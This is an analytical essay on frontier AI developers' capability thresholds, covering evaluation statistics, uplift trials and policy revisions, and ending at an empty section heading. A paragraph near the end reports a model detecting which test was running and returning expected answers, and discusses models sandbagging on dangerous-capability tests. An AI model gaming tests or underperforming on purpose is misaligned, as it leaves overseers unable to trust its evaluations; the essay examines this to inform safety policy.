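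| OpenAI, Critical (cybersecurity) | develops working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in multiple hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | "hardened", "novel", "without human intervention" |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons | "significantly", "basic technical backgrounds" |
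| Anthropic, CB-2 | gives comparable help with novel chemical or biological weapons | "novel" |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | gives actors with low to medium resources uplift in reference scenarios, resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale | "low to medium resources", "reference scenarios", "severe scale" |
| DeepSeek, L3 | equals or exceeds the leading reference models in an area of risk | "reference models", and "margin of safety" in the remedy |

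Some of these words are vague. If a model raises novices' success rate at a procedure from 5% to 15%, one evaluator could call that significant help because their chances tripled, while another could disagree because 85% still fail. "Basic technical backgrounds", like "novice" in Karnofsky's example, covers both a chemistry graduate who has never grown a cell culture and a microbiology graduate who has spent most of a year growing them. A trial that recruited people like the microbiology graduate would probably produce more successes, with and without the model.

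OpenAI's Critical threshold looks more exact, but the company has phrased it in two different ways. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*, the framework requires that the model develop exploits "without human intervention". When OpenAI placed its model Astra at this level in September 2026, its *Path to Astra* said the model could do so "without a person guiding each step". If an operator has to step in twice during a week-long attack to get the model out of a dead end, the model meets the looser description but arguably fails the stricter one.

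Google DeepMind's wording poses a different problem. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a developer that took the phrase literally would have to estimate the risk before it could say whether a model had the capability. Bengio and colleagues observed that such estimates are hard to make. The reference scenarios make this easier because testers can check whether a model would help with specific steps of a specific attack, but whoever writes the scenarios then decides part of what the threshold means.

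Anthropic has changed the upper of its two levels more than once. In March 2025 it added a threshold for abilities that could "substantially uplift" weapons development by moderately resourced state programmes. By 2026 the upper level covered novel weapons, and in May 2026 Anthropic revised it again to match more closely the kind of attack it feared. A slightly altered version of a known pathogen might or might not count as novel, and the answer could change which safeguards apply.

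### DeepSeek's moving trigger

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou known for letting anyone download its models, published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. The summary reaffirmed the company's commitment to open weights but set conditions under which it would not publish them. By the next day the file had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which relied on copies saved by readers. The removal leaves the policy's standing unclear, but the policy is still worth examining because it uses a kind of trigger that none of the other three companies uses in these thresholds.

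DeepSeek assesses four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. In each area it asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level. The question about tendencies goes beyond a pure capability threshold. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that can and is also inclined to. The company assesses downloads separately from its hosted service, and it tests every model intended for download without the filters that run on its servers.

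The results place a model in one of three tiers for each area. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, gives the fullest account of them:

- At L1 the model is below the strongest open-weight model in DeepSeek's reference set. DeepSeek may publish the weights after routine assessment.
- At L2 it equals or exceeds that model but is below the leading systems. DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to certain "red lines", prefer safeguards that keep working after release, consider releasing in stages, and get the approval of an internal ethics committee.
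- At L3 it equals or exceeds the leading systems. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the red-line analysis finds a margin of safety, which the company records internally.

The tiers therefore depend on what other companies have built. Suppose that on a test of hacking ability the strongest open-weight model scores 60 and the leading reference model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 82 is at L3. If a year later the strongest open-weight model scores 85 and the leading reference model scores 95, the same DeepSeek model is at L1. The company could then publish it after routine assessment, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker as before.

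A trigger of this kind is reasonable as a rough measure of marginal risk, because withholding a model protects few people if attackers can already download a stronger one. It is also practical, because developers can compare scores without first deciding how much hacking ability is too much. But if several developers followed the same rule, each release would raise the threshold for the others, and a model at L1 would not get a red-line analysis even if the strongest open-weight model had already passed a red line. DeepSeek has two protections against this. It undertakes to record a model's contribution to cumulative risk as well as marginal risk, and it says it will not release any model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable.

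The trigger can also apply to a harmless model, because the best new model in an area would be classified as L3 even if no existing system there is dangerous. This is less serious than it might seem, since L3 requires DeepSeek to presume against publishing the weights only until its analysis shows that the model is far enough from the red lines, rather than imposing an outright ban.

Those red lines are meant to supply the fixed limits that the tiers lack. According to 观察者网, DeepSeek took them from a framework by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which defines risks by the setting in which a model operates, the source of the threat and the ability that enables it. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* quotes DeepSeek as saying that the lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. The accounts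 of the policy give no figure for the margin, and 程 lists quantifying it among the problems the industry has yet to solve.

DeepSeek does promise that the document published with each new model will give the reasons for its release and summarize the test results. That would be a considerable change in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in the same Bulgarian report, counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for about 31 of them (3.6%).

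### Harm, knowledge and remedy in the four policies

Of Manson's three parts of a precautionary rule, the harm condition is the one the four developers specify most fully compared with the older texts. "Serious or irreversible damage" could mean the loss of a pond, but these companies name weapons, attacks on critical systems, or mass manipulation. OpenAI also quantifies severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google DeepMind's "severe scale" is looser, and DeepSeek's tiers contain no level of harm until the red-line analysis. Even so, a company with any of these policies could dismiss many imagined dangers as too small to count.

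The remedies are also fairly definite. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model at High, and during development for a model at Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company says it will delay deployment or add safeguards if the risk is unacceptable. Google DeepMind expects a safety case, a reasoned argument that the measures in place have made the risk acceptable. DeepSeek's last resort is to keep the weights private.

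A remedy can be much more detailed than a sentence in a policy. In October 2024 Anthropic described the safeguards it planned for models that reached certain thresholds. It would check who could use the model with reduced protections, filter requests and answers in real time, run a slower review of finished conversations, and respond quickly to new jailbreaks. The company called these descriptions non-binding. It has since made its remedy more flexible, and its policy has stated since April 2026 that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, even when the policy does not require it.

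Much less of the knowledge condition has been met. Even METR's general definition of a capability threshold includes a harm and a remedy but no standard of evidence.

Thresholds settle one question of evidence in advance. Under the older texts, a regulator had to judge whether an activity might cause harm. A developer with a threshold splits this judgement in two. When it writes its framework, it decides which ability would be dangerous enough to need safeguards. At release, it only has to find out whether the model has that ability, not predict an actual attack. This is an advance because a laboratory can test for an ability without having to guess the intentions of strangers, which it cannot test.

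Most of the wording does not specify how sure the developer must be about the ability. Karnofsky's "substantial chance" describes how often the user would succeed, not how confident the developer is about that figure. Suppose a company sets the line at a 20% success rate for novices and runs a trial with 20 of them, of whom 3 succeed. The observed rate is 15%, but with so few volunteers a 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. If the company must apply safeguards unless it can show that the rate is below 20%, it must apply them here. If it must apply them only once it can show that the rate is 20% or more, the same result allows it to release the model without them.

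DeepSeek comes closest to an answer at L3, where doubt counts against publishing the weights. The Wingspread signatories similarly placed the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity, but neither they nor DeepSeek states how convincing the proof must be. DeepSeek also decides whether the proof it has to supply is good enough.

### Rules and standards

Filled and empty conditions correspond to what the legal economist Louis Kaplow calls rules and standards in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). For Kaplow, a rule gets its content before people act, and a standard gets its content afterwards, when someone applies it. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at excessive speed is a standard, because drivers learn what counts as excessive only when a court decides their case.

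A rule takes more work to write, because lawmakers have to study the question beforehand, and that work is wasted if the situation never arises. A standard takes more work to apply, because drivers have to guess what it requires and courts have to decide case by case. Kaplow concluded that rules tend to be better for conduct that recurs often in much the same form, and standards for conduct that is rare or varied. Several companies face the same questions about novices and weapons each time they release a frontier model, which favours a rule. But the models change quickly, and a test that suits this year's may be useless for next year's, which favours a standard.

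The Rio and Wingspread texts consist almost entirely of standards. A capability threshold turns part of the decision into a rule, and the main benefit is that the rule is set in advance. People who set a threshold before a particular product depends on it do not know whose work it will delay or how much revenue it will cost. With GPT-2, by contrast, OpenAI decided how much weight to give each result after seeing it. A fixed threshold also lets a company plan. Karnofsky expects if-then commitments to help developers work out which protections they need and by when, so that safeguards that take a long time to develop are ready when a model requires them.

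Setting the threshold early also makes agreement easier. Karnofsky points out that people can accept an if-then commitment without agreeing on whether the danger is near. Someone who expects models to guide novices through weapons production next year will want the safeguards ready, while someone who expects it in thirty years, or never, can sign the same commitment believing it will seldom apply. The sceptic still has to pay for the tests, and will object if a faulty test triggers expensive safeguards for a harmless model. The commitment also doesn't reconcile people who disagree about whether the capability would lead to harm. A person who thinks that terrorists lack materials, and that better advice would make no difference, has no reason to accept the threshold, however soon models might reach it.

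These benefits shrink with every word that someone has to interpret at the time of release. "Significantly" and "margin of safety" are standards inside what looks like a rule. In Kaplow's setting, a judge with no stake in the journey would decide whether the driver had gone too fast, whereas a developer usually interprets its own safety framework, often when a finished product is waiting. The developer could reduce this problem by publishing examples with the threshold, such as trial results that would and would not count as significant help. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly commits signatories to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk and explain how these guide their decisions, according to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

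### The argument that thresholds replace precaution

If thresholds could do everything their supporters might hope for, a developer would no longer need a precautionary principle. It would check each model against a list and do what the list required. The argument for this conclusion has four premises:

1. Every route from a model to severe harm depends on an ability for which the developer has set a threshold.
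2. Below each threshold the risk is acceptable without special safeguards, and above it the required safeguards make the risk acceptable.
3. The developer can establish before release whether a model has reached each threshold.
4. The developer applies the safeguards that its thresholds require, and delays the release until they are ready.

If all four are true, every model the developer releases carries an acceptable risk, because it either falls below every threshold or has the safeguards its abilities require. Nobody has to decide what to do about a possible but unproven harm, the decision that critics said precaution could not guide.

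The premise about conduct is that the developer keeps its word. We can assume this when judging the design of the developer's promise, because breaking a promise doesn't show that it was badly designed. The other three premises are open to doubt even if the developer follows its framework.

It may be impossible to establish whether a model has crossed the threshold. The trial with 20 novices did not settle the question, and a company with such a result has to choose whether it would rather risk overestimating the model's ability or underestimating it. Precaution has always involved this kind of choice, but here the uncertainty is about an ability instead of a harm. OpenAI made the choice in August 2026. Help Net Security reports that the company tightened its controls on Astra and paused work that did not meet them, when it had not classified the model as Critical but could not yet rule out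 that it was at that level.

The level itself may lack a justification. A threshold of 20% for novices' success is precise, but that doesn't make 19% tolerable. To defend the figure, a developer would have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how much damage each success would do, and what benefits the safeguards would sacrifice. If nobody can estimate these things well, the developer has to set the threshold by judgement, and a cautious person will set it lower than a bold one. DeepSeek initially avoids this problem by defining its tiers relative to other models, but the problem returns when it measures the distance to a red line.

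The list of risks may also be incomplete. A developer has to think of a dangerous ability before it can write a threshold or design a test for it, whereas Anthropic's imaginary carmaker already knew to test for a rocket boost. If a model has a dangerous ability that nobody has listed, the framework requires no safeguard, and anyone who wants to restrict the release has to argue from incomplete evidence of harm, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

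## Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

The imagined trial with 20 novices did not settle whether the model had reached its threshold. A threshold therefore needs a second rule for inconclusive evidence. That rule can require safeguards unless the developer has ruled out that the model has crossed the threshold, or only once the developer has shown that it has.

### Twenty trials and two decisions

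Suppose a model must have safeguards if it succeeds at a dangerous task at least 5% of the time. The developer has the model attempt the task 20 times, and it fails every time. The model could still be over the threshold, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all 20 attempts in about one test out of eight.

When a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, statisticians express the uncertainty about its true success rate with a one-sided 95% upper bound. This is the highest success rate at which 20 failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time. If the true rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)²⁰, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.14. The developer can rule out a success rate above 14% with 95% confidence, but not one of 6% or 10%, so the model may be over the threshold.

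Suppose the model succeeds 3 times. The observed rate is 15%, three times the threshold. But the lower bound is about 4%, which is the lowest true rate that would give at least a 5% chance of 3 or more successes. A model slightly below the threshold could have succeeded 3 times by luck, so the developer has not shown that this one has crossed it.

With any score from 0 to 3, the two rules give opposite decisions on the same data. More trials narrow the range of disagreement.

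| Trials | Crossing ruled out | Rules disagree | Crossing shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | No score is low enough | 0 to 3 successes | 4 or more |
| 100 | 0 or 1 success | 2 to 9 successes | 10 or more |

If a model fails all of 100 trials, the upper bound on its success rate falls to about 3%, which is low enough to clear it. With only 20 trials, a developer that must rule out crossing the threshold would add safeguards whatever the score. It needs at least 59 trials to clear a model, even one that fails every time. The opposite rule, which requires safeguards only if the test shows that the model has crossed the threshold, errs in the other direction. A model with a true success rate of 10% would succeed 3 times or fewer in 87% of 20-trial tests, so it would usually be released without safeguards. Even with 1,000 trials, the two rules disagree when the observed success rate is between about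 4% and 6%, because some models are close to the threshold.

These calculations also assume that the attempts are a fair sample of the real task. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company's report on the model's tests and safeguards, warns that its confidence intervals mostly reflect chance variation across repeated attempts at the same problems. They leave out much of the variation between problems, so they can be too narrow, especially when a model has had few attempts and has failed or passed nearly all of them.

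### How much proof the stakes require

The 95% in these bounds is a convention that doesn't depend on the consequences of a mistake. A developer can instead derive the standard of proof from the stakes. Let C be the cost of the safeguards, L the loss they would prevent if the model is dangerous, and p the probability that it is dangerous. Adding the safeguards costs C in either case. Omitting them leads to a loss of L only if the model is dangerous, so the expected loss is pL. The developer should therefore add the safeguards when pL is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

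Suppose the safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent a loss of $20 billion. C/L is then 1 in 1,000, so the developer must be at least 99.9% sure that the model is below the threshold before it leaves them out. Suppose also that before the test it considers every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. After 20 failures, the probability that the true rate is above the 5% threshold is 0.95²¹, or about 34%. After 100 failures it is 0.95¹⁰¹, or about 0.6%, which easily meets the 95% convention but is still more than five times the 0.1% limit. The developer would need 134 failures in a row to get below that limit.

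If the only available remedy were a delay costing $2 billion, C/L would be 10%, and 44 failures in a row would justify a release. The right standard of proof therefore depends on the remedy. When a cheap filter could prevent an enormous loss, skipping it requires something like ruling out the danger. A remedy that costs more than half the loss it prevents makes sense only if the model is more likely than not to be dangerous.

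In practice a developer may not be able to estimate L. If the loss could be anything from $1 billion to $1 trillion, the $20 million safeguard becomes worthwhile at a probability between 2% and 0.002%. A developer confident that the probability is at least 5% can add the safeguard without settling the size of the loss, but one whose estimates run from 0.001% to 1% can't use the formula to decide. If someone treats the loss as infinite, C/L falls to zero and any conceivable danger justifies any safeguard, which is Manson's catastrophe principle again.

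The probability is no easier to estimate. The 34% and 0.6% above depend on the assumption that all success rates were equally likely before the test, and a developer that began with a different belief would get different figures from the same test. When nobody can defend a starting belief, the developer can still use the formula to find the probability at which its decision should change. It then has to judge whether the probability for its model is above or below that figure.

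### Claude Opus 4 and the uplift trial

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, which took effect on 14 May 2025, required the company to show that a model was far enough below each threshold, or else act as though it had crossed. To clear a model, Anthropic had to map the likely routes to harm and find "strong evidence" from tests that the model lacked the skills they required. It also had to check that researchers could not draw those skills out of a version without safety training, and forecast how far the model might improve before the next round of tests. Anthropic set no numerical standard for "strong evidence". It foresaw a long period in which it might have no proof that models were close to a threshold but still be unable to rule out the risk to its satisfaction.

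That period began within the month, with Claude Opus 4. The threshold was a forerunner of CB-1 that also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic mostly ran what it called rule-out evaluations, in which a poor score shows that a model is below the threshold. Rule-in evaluations, which show that a model has crossed it, are much harder to run and typically involve trials with people. Few companies had attempted one. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers, and only Anthropic has an entry.

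In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, each plus or minus 13 points, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53 times. In its threat analysis, Anthropic had classed an uplift of 2.8 times or less as acceptable and 5 times or more as a significant additional risk.

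Opus 4 was therefore in the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered the result too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. The margins of error support this, since the uplift would have been 2.8 times if the group with Opus 4 had averaged 70%. Anthropic also regarded written plans as a weak proxy for a real attack, which requires materials, persistence and practical skill. Relying on plans could make the trial overstate or understate the danger, and every participant made critical errors.

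The upper figure is harder to interpret. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) pointed out that five times the internet group's 25% would be 125%, and that Anthropic had not said whether scores could exceed 100%. If they could not, even a flawless plan would have meant an uplift of only 4 times. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the difference between the two groups' average scores, it would have required a score of 105%. If both assumptions are right, the trial could have cleared Opus 4 but could not have shown that it had crossed the threshold.

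The other tests gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling the ability out and one above 80% as ruling it in, with more testing required in between. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. It did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern, though Anthropic thought the hand grading was unreliable. Deloitte's specialists found that the model substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but in others it made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

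Anthropic released a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, under its lower standard, ASL-2. Sonnet 4 had an uplift of 1.70 times and clearly did worse than Opus 4 with the specialists, but it scored 55% and about 64% on the virology tasks, also in the middle range. Anthropic evidently applied its rule to the evidence as a whole rather than to each test. That is sensible when individual tests are noisy, but it means an outsider with all the scores could not have worked out which model would get the stronger safeguards.

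Anthropic activated the stronger ASL-3 standard for Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls this "a precautionary measure" and states that the company had not determined whether the model needed it. The decision was based only partly on test results. After its previous release, Anthropic had also decided to protect its next frontier model even if the need was unproven, so that the safeguards would be ready in time and its staff could learn from running them. The main safeguard, a set of real-time filters for biological weapons, required a moderate amount of extra computing and blocked some legitimate questions. Anthropic reserved the right to relax the protections if it found that the model was below the threshold.

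When safeguards impose so little burden and the possible loss is thousands of lives, a low probability of danger is enough to justify them. Ho and Berg reached much the same conclusion from outside Anthropic. They considered ASL-3 largely justified because the tests could not rule out that a model could help amateurs make biological weapons, though they did not think the tests were strong evidence that it could.

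### OpenAI's designations without definitive evidence

Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the model as High in biology and chemistry but said that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice, and that it was taking a precautionary approach.

OpenAI based the decision partly on its belief that several recent improvements, which each looked minor, could together take a model over the threshold. Its earlier models had already been very close to High, and ChatGPT agent was a little better. This is a good reason not to compare each model only with the one before it, but it does not identify which improvement takes a model over the threshold.

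ChatGPT agent scored below the median expert's 42% at finding errors in published laboratory procedures. It correctly answered 4 of ten very hard biology questions that require thorough literature searches, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts who spent several hours with the agent thought it could compress days of research into minutes. They also found that it got some details wrong, in ways that could set back even someone with some experience by months.

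Fortune (2025) quoted someone at OpenAI who could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but believed that, given the stakes, it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards. OpenAI repeated the precautionary wording for GPT-5 and was still treating new models as High in biology in February 2026, so its response to one model's results had become its normal practice for later models.

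In that month OpenAI extended the approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that every severely harmful cyberattack the company analysed had required three skills: finding usable flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. OpenAI had a test for each skill, and a model that failed any of them was probably below High. But passing all three was "necessary but not sufficient", because the tests were easier than real attacks. One test covered only web applications, for instance, and the practice networks in another had no defenders to notice an intrusion.

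GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High and applied the corresponding safeguards. It scored 90% on the consistency test, while GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged not consistent enough for High, had scored 87%. The test consisted of 34 tasks, each run three times, so the difference is about 3 successes in 102 attempts. OpenAI considered other evidence too, but a small change in a score can alter a model's status when the company relies on tests that can rule out danger but can't prove it.

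The label can also conceal how weak the finding is. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-5.3-Codex in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) as "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. The system card claims only that OpenAI could not be certain the model was below that level. A reader who took Altman literally would think OpenAI had shown that the model reached it.

### The zone of ambiguity and the novice trial

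Later in February 2026, while explaining a broader revision of its policy, Anthropic acknowledged that such doubt had become normal. It said fixed capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the science of evaluation was not good enough to establish whether they had passed it. Anthropic said it had taken "a precautionary approach" in those cases and applied the safeguards.

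Anthropic called this condition a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as its example. Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but these results were not enough to make a strong case that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported an extensive trial in a wet laboratory, where people handle real biological materials, and those results were ambiguous too.

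A trial with 153 novices illustrates how this can happen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned the novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone while attempting laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus. Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the others (6.6%). These numbers are far too small to reveal a modest effect in either direction.

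The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI raised the chance of success at a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them. Given this range, a developer that adds safeguards only once someone has shown uplift could leave them out, while one that adds them unless someone has ruled out a doubling could keep them.

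The trial still shows that very large uplift from mid-2025 models is unlikely for this kind of work. It also gives some support to the view that a lack of practical skill holds novices back more than a lack of advice does, and suggests that high scores on written biology tests can overstate how much a model helps beginners in the lab.

Anthropic also regretted the ambiguity because it had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. A company that is unsure of its own finding can still protect its own model without anyone else's agreement, but it has what Anthropic called a "weak external case" for asking others to do the same. To get a rule for the whole industry, it would have to convince developers that would rather wait for proof.

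### Whether better tests would remove the doubt

Defenders of thresholds can reply that evaluation is a young science and that the doubt will shrink as tests improve. The case of OpenAI's model Astra supports them. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The precautionary stage lasted 25 days, until OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, after further testing, that the model did meet the threshold.

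The new evidence differed in kind from the evidence for GPT-5.3-Codex. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all of them in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. While working on them, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found new flaws in both, broke out of the browser's protective sandbox to run commands on the computer, and gave an ordinary user's account full control. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, stated without qualification that Astra "meets our Critical threshold".

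Even in this case, OpenAI had to use some judgement. The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and the post describes successful attacks on one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to decide that these, together with its other results, were enough. An outsider who disagreed would be arguing about whether the ability Astra had demonstrated met the threshold, and no longer about whether Astra had that ability.

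Testers can more easily show that a model has crossed a threshold in cybersecurity than in biology, because they can run a real attack on their own machines and see whether it works. In biology, they have to rely on plans, questions and harmless procedures. One working exploit proves that a model can produce one, but a model that fails every test might still succeed with better instructions or tools, which is why OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. So better tests are likely to help developers show that a model has crossed a threshold before they help them rule it out.

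Tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic used a set of virology questions on which experts average 22.1%, and its older model Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten that score before Opus 4 came out. Ho and Berg found the same pattern on most public biology tests, where models went from scoring well below experts in early 2023 to scoring well above them. They think a poor score on these tests is good evidence of low risk, but a good score is hard to interpret because the questions leave out so much of the real work. Once models do well on a test, it can therefore no longer rule out danger, but it doesn't prove danger either. Developers can write harder tests, as OpenAI did for Astra, but they have to keep doing so, and results from a set of 20 new problems are again uncertain because the sample is small.

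More troubling, a model might recognise a test and behave differently in it. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use, so a dangerous ability could escape notice before release. Anthropic saw a simple version of this in programming, when Opus 4 tried to pass a software test by writing code that checked which test was running and returned the answer that test expected. That made the model look better than it was, but a model could also deliberately do badly on a weapons test, and the developer could then wrongly rule out the ability.

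Developers can reduce this error. OpenAI counts refusals in its biology tests as successes, so that a model does not appear incapable because it declined to answer, and both companies test versions of their models without safety training. Neither measure would catch a model that attempted the task and failed on purpose. Deliberate failure affects the two rules unequally, because Astra's exploits worked whether or not it knew it was being watched, but a low score is reassuring only if the model was trying to succeed.

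Trials with people avoid some of these problems but take longer. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave about one month as the ideal time for testing a model and reaching a decision. The novice trial ran through the summer of 2025, and its results appeared in 2026, after the companies had released stronger models. Anthropic has complained about this kind of delay. A late result is still useful if it shows strong uplift, since a more capable successor will probably provide at least as much. A finding of little uplift goes out of date much sooner, because the next model may provide more. Ho and Berg suggest running such studies at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for every release. Developers could then check how well their quick tests predict what people achieve in a laboratory, which would make the quick tests more informative for later models.

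Meanwhile, the cost of acting on doubt may rise. Anthropic found that it could implement ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost, but it does not expect to be able to do so at higher levels. It cites a report on protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers, in which the research organisation RAND judged that standard of security "currently not possible". If a company cannot provide such protection and cannot rule out that its model needs it, the only remaining precaution is to withhold the model or stop developing it. C then includes the whole value of the release, and the decision depends on the estimates of p and L that the company hoped its threshold would make unnecessary.

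## A numerical threshold in dispute: Anthropic's test for AI-accelerated research

Some of the doubt about weapons and hacking thresholds comes from vague words such as "significantly" and "novel". Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes a number. The company can meet it by using AI to make two years of progress in one. Even with a number, it is disputed whether the threshold has been met. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic wrote that its newest released model had not met it, and on 10 November it wrote that the company had.

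Anthropic set this threshold because faster AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner. If its models speed up its research, the next model arrives sooner and can speed up the research further, a loop researchers call recursive self-improvement. Models might then become able to help someone build a weapon before anyone has prepared the safeguards.

### The definition and how it changed

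Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, there are two ways to meet the threshold. One is for the company's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires all of the following:

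- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research.
- The new rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has observed without such contributions, over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
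- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

In Anthropic's example of the doubling, a developer normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, it would make two years of progress in one, a gain of 81 times (9 × 9) rather than 18.

The rate is the only condition with a number. Anthropic hasn't said how probable something must be to count as "plausible" or "likely", or how confident the company must be to say it expects a doubling.

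Anthropic reached this definition in stages. It added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. A model reached the lower level if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. The upper level was a dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic already defined as two years of progress at the 2018–2024 average rate in a single year. It measured progress as the combined growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the lower level was becoming harder to rule out, and that ruling it out took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the lower level and kept the doubled rate of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) revised the definition in April, and the company revised it again in July.

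| Version | What progress must be double | What must happen if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (24 February) | The pace of AI progress from 2018 to 2024 | Not stated |
| 3.1 (2 April) | The rate expected without significant AI contributions | It "could lead to" even greater acceleration |
| 3.4 (8 July) | That rate, and also the fastest extended rate observed without such contributions | It "seems likely to lead to" even greater acceleration |

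In February, Anthropic's test was whether "a model" could compress two years of progress into one. This could mean either that capabilities would improve twice as fast or that researchers would become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic chose the first meaning, added the words "observe or expect", and based the test on the company's overall pace instead of what one model could do.

The July revision dealt with a different problem. Anthropic reasoned that if AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may well continue at the same pace instead of accelerating. Suppose a company's models used to gain 15 points a year on some index of ability. The easy improvements have since run out, so the gain would now be 8 points a year without AI, but with AI it is 16. This is double what it would have been without AI, as the April wording required, but far from double the old rate, as the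 July wording requires. Anthropic's reasoning makes sense for a threshold meant to catch the start of runaway improvement, but the company would owe half its progress to AI and still be below the threshold. In the July changelog, Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Faster researchers and faster progress

The choice between progress and productivity matters because the two can differ greatly. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day into its software as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure in several economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers could produce. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

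Even if Kwa is right, Anthropic's models might not be improving twice as fast. If researchers spend 50 days of a project writing code and 50 days waiting for experiments to run, AI that makes the coding four times as fast shortens the project from 100 days to 62.5, a speedup of only 1.6 times. Progress might also speed up less than projects do, for example if researchers have already tried the best ideas.

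Workers' estimates of their own productivity are weaker evidence still. In a survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI but put the increase in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt even those figures. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a claimed fourfold gain at Anthropic, taken literally, would be worth as much as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and attending meetings, and finds that very unlikely. By autumn, according to The Indian Express, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model were reporting an average twelvefold gain in informal polls and interviews, far above any estimate of the company's actual progress.

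### The evidence from February to November

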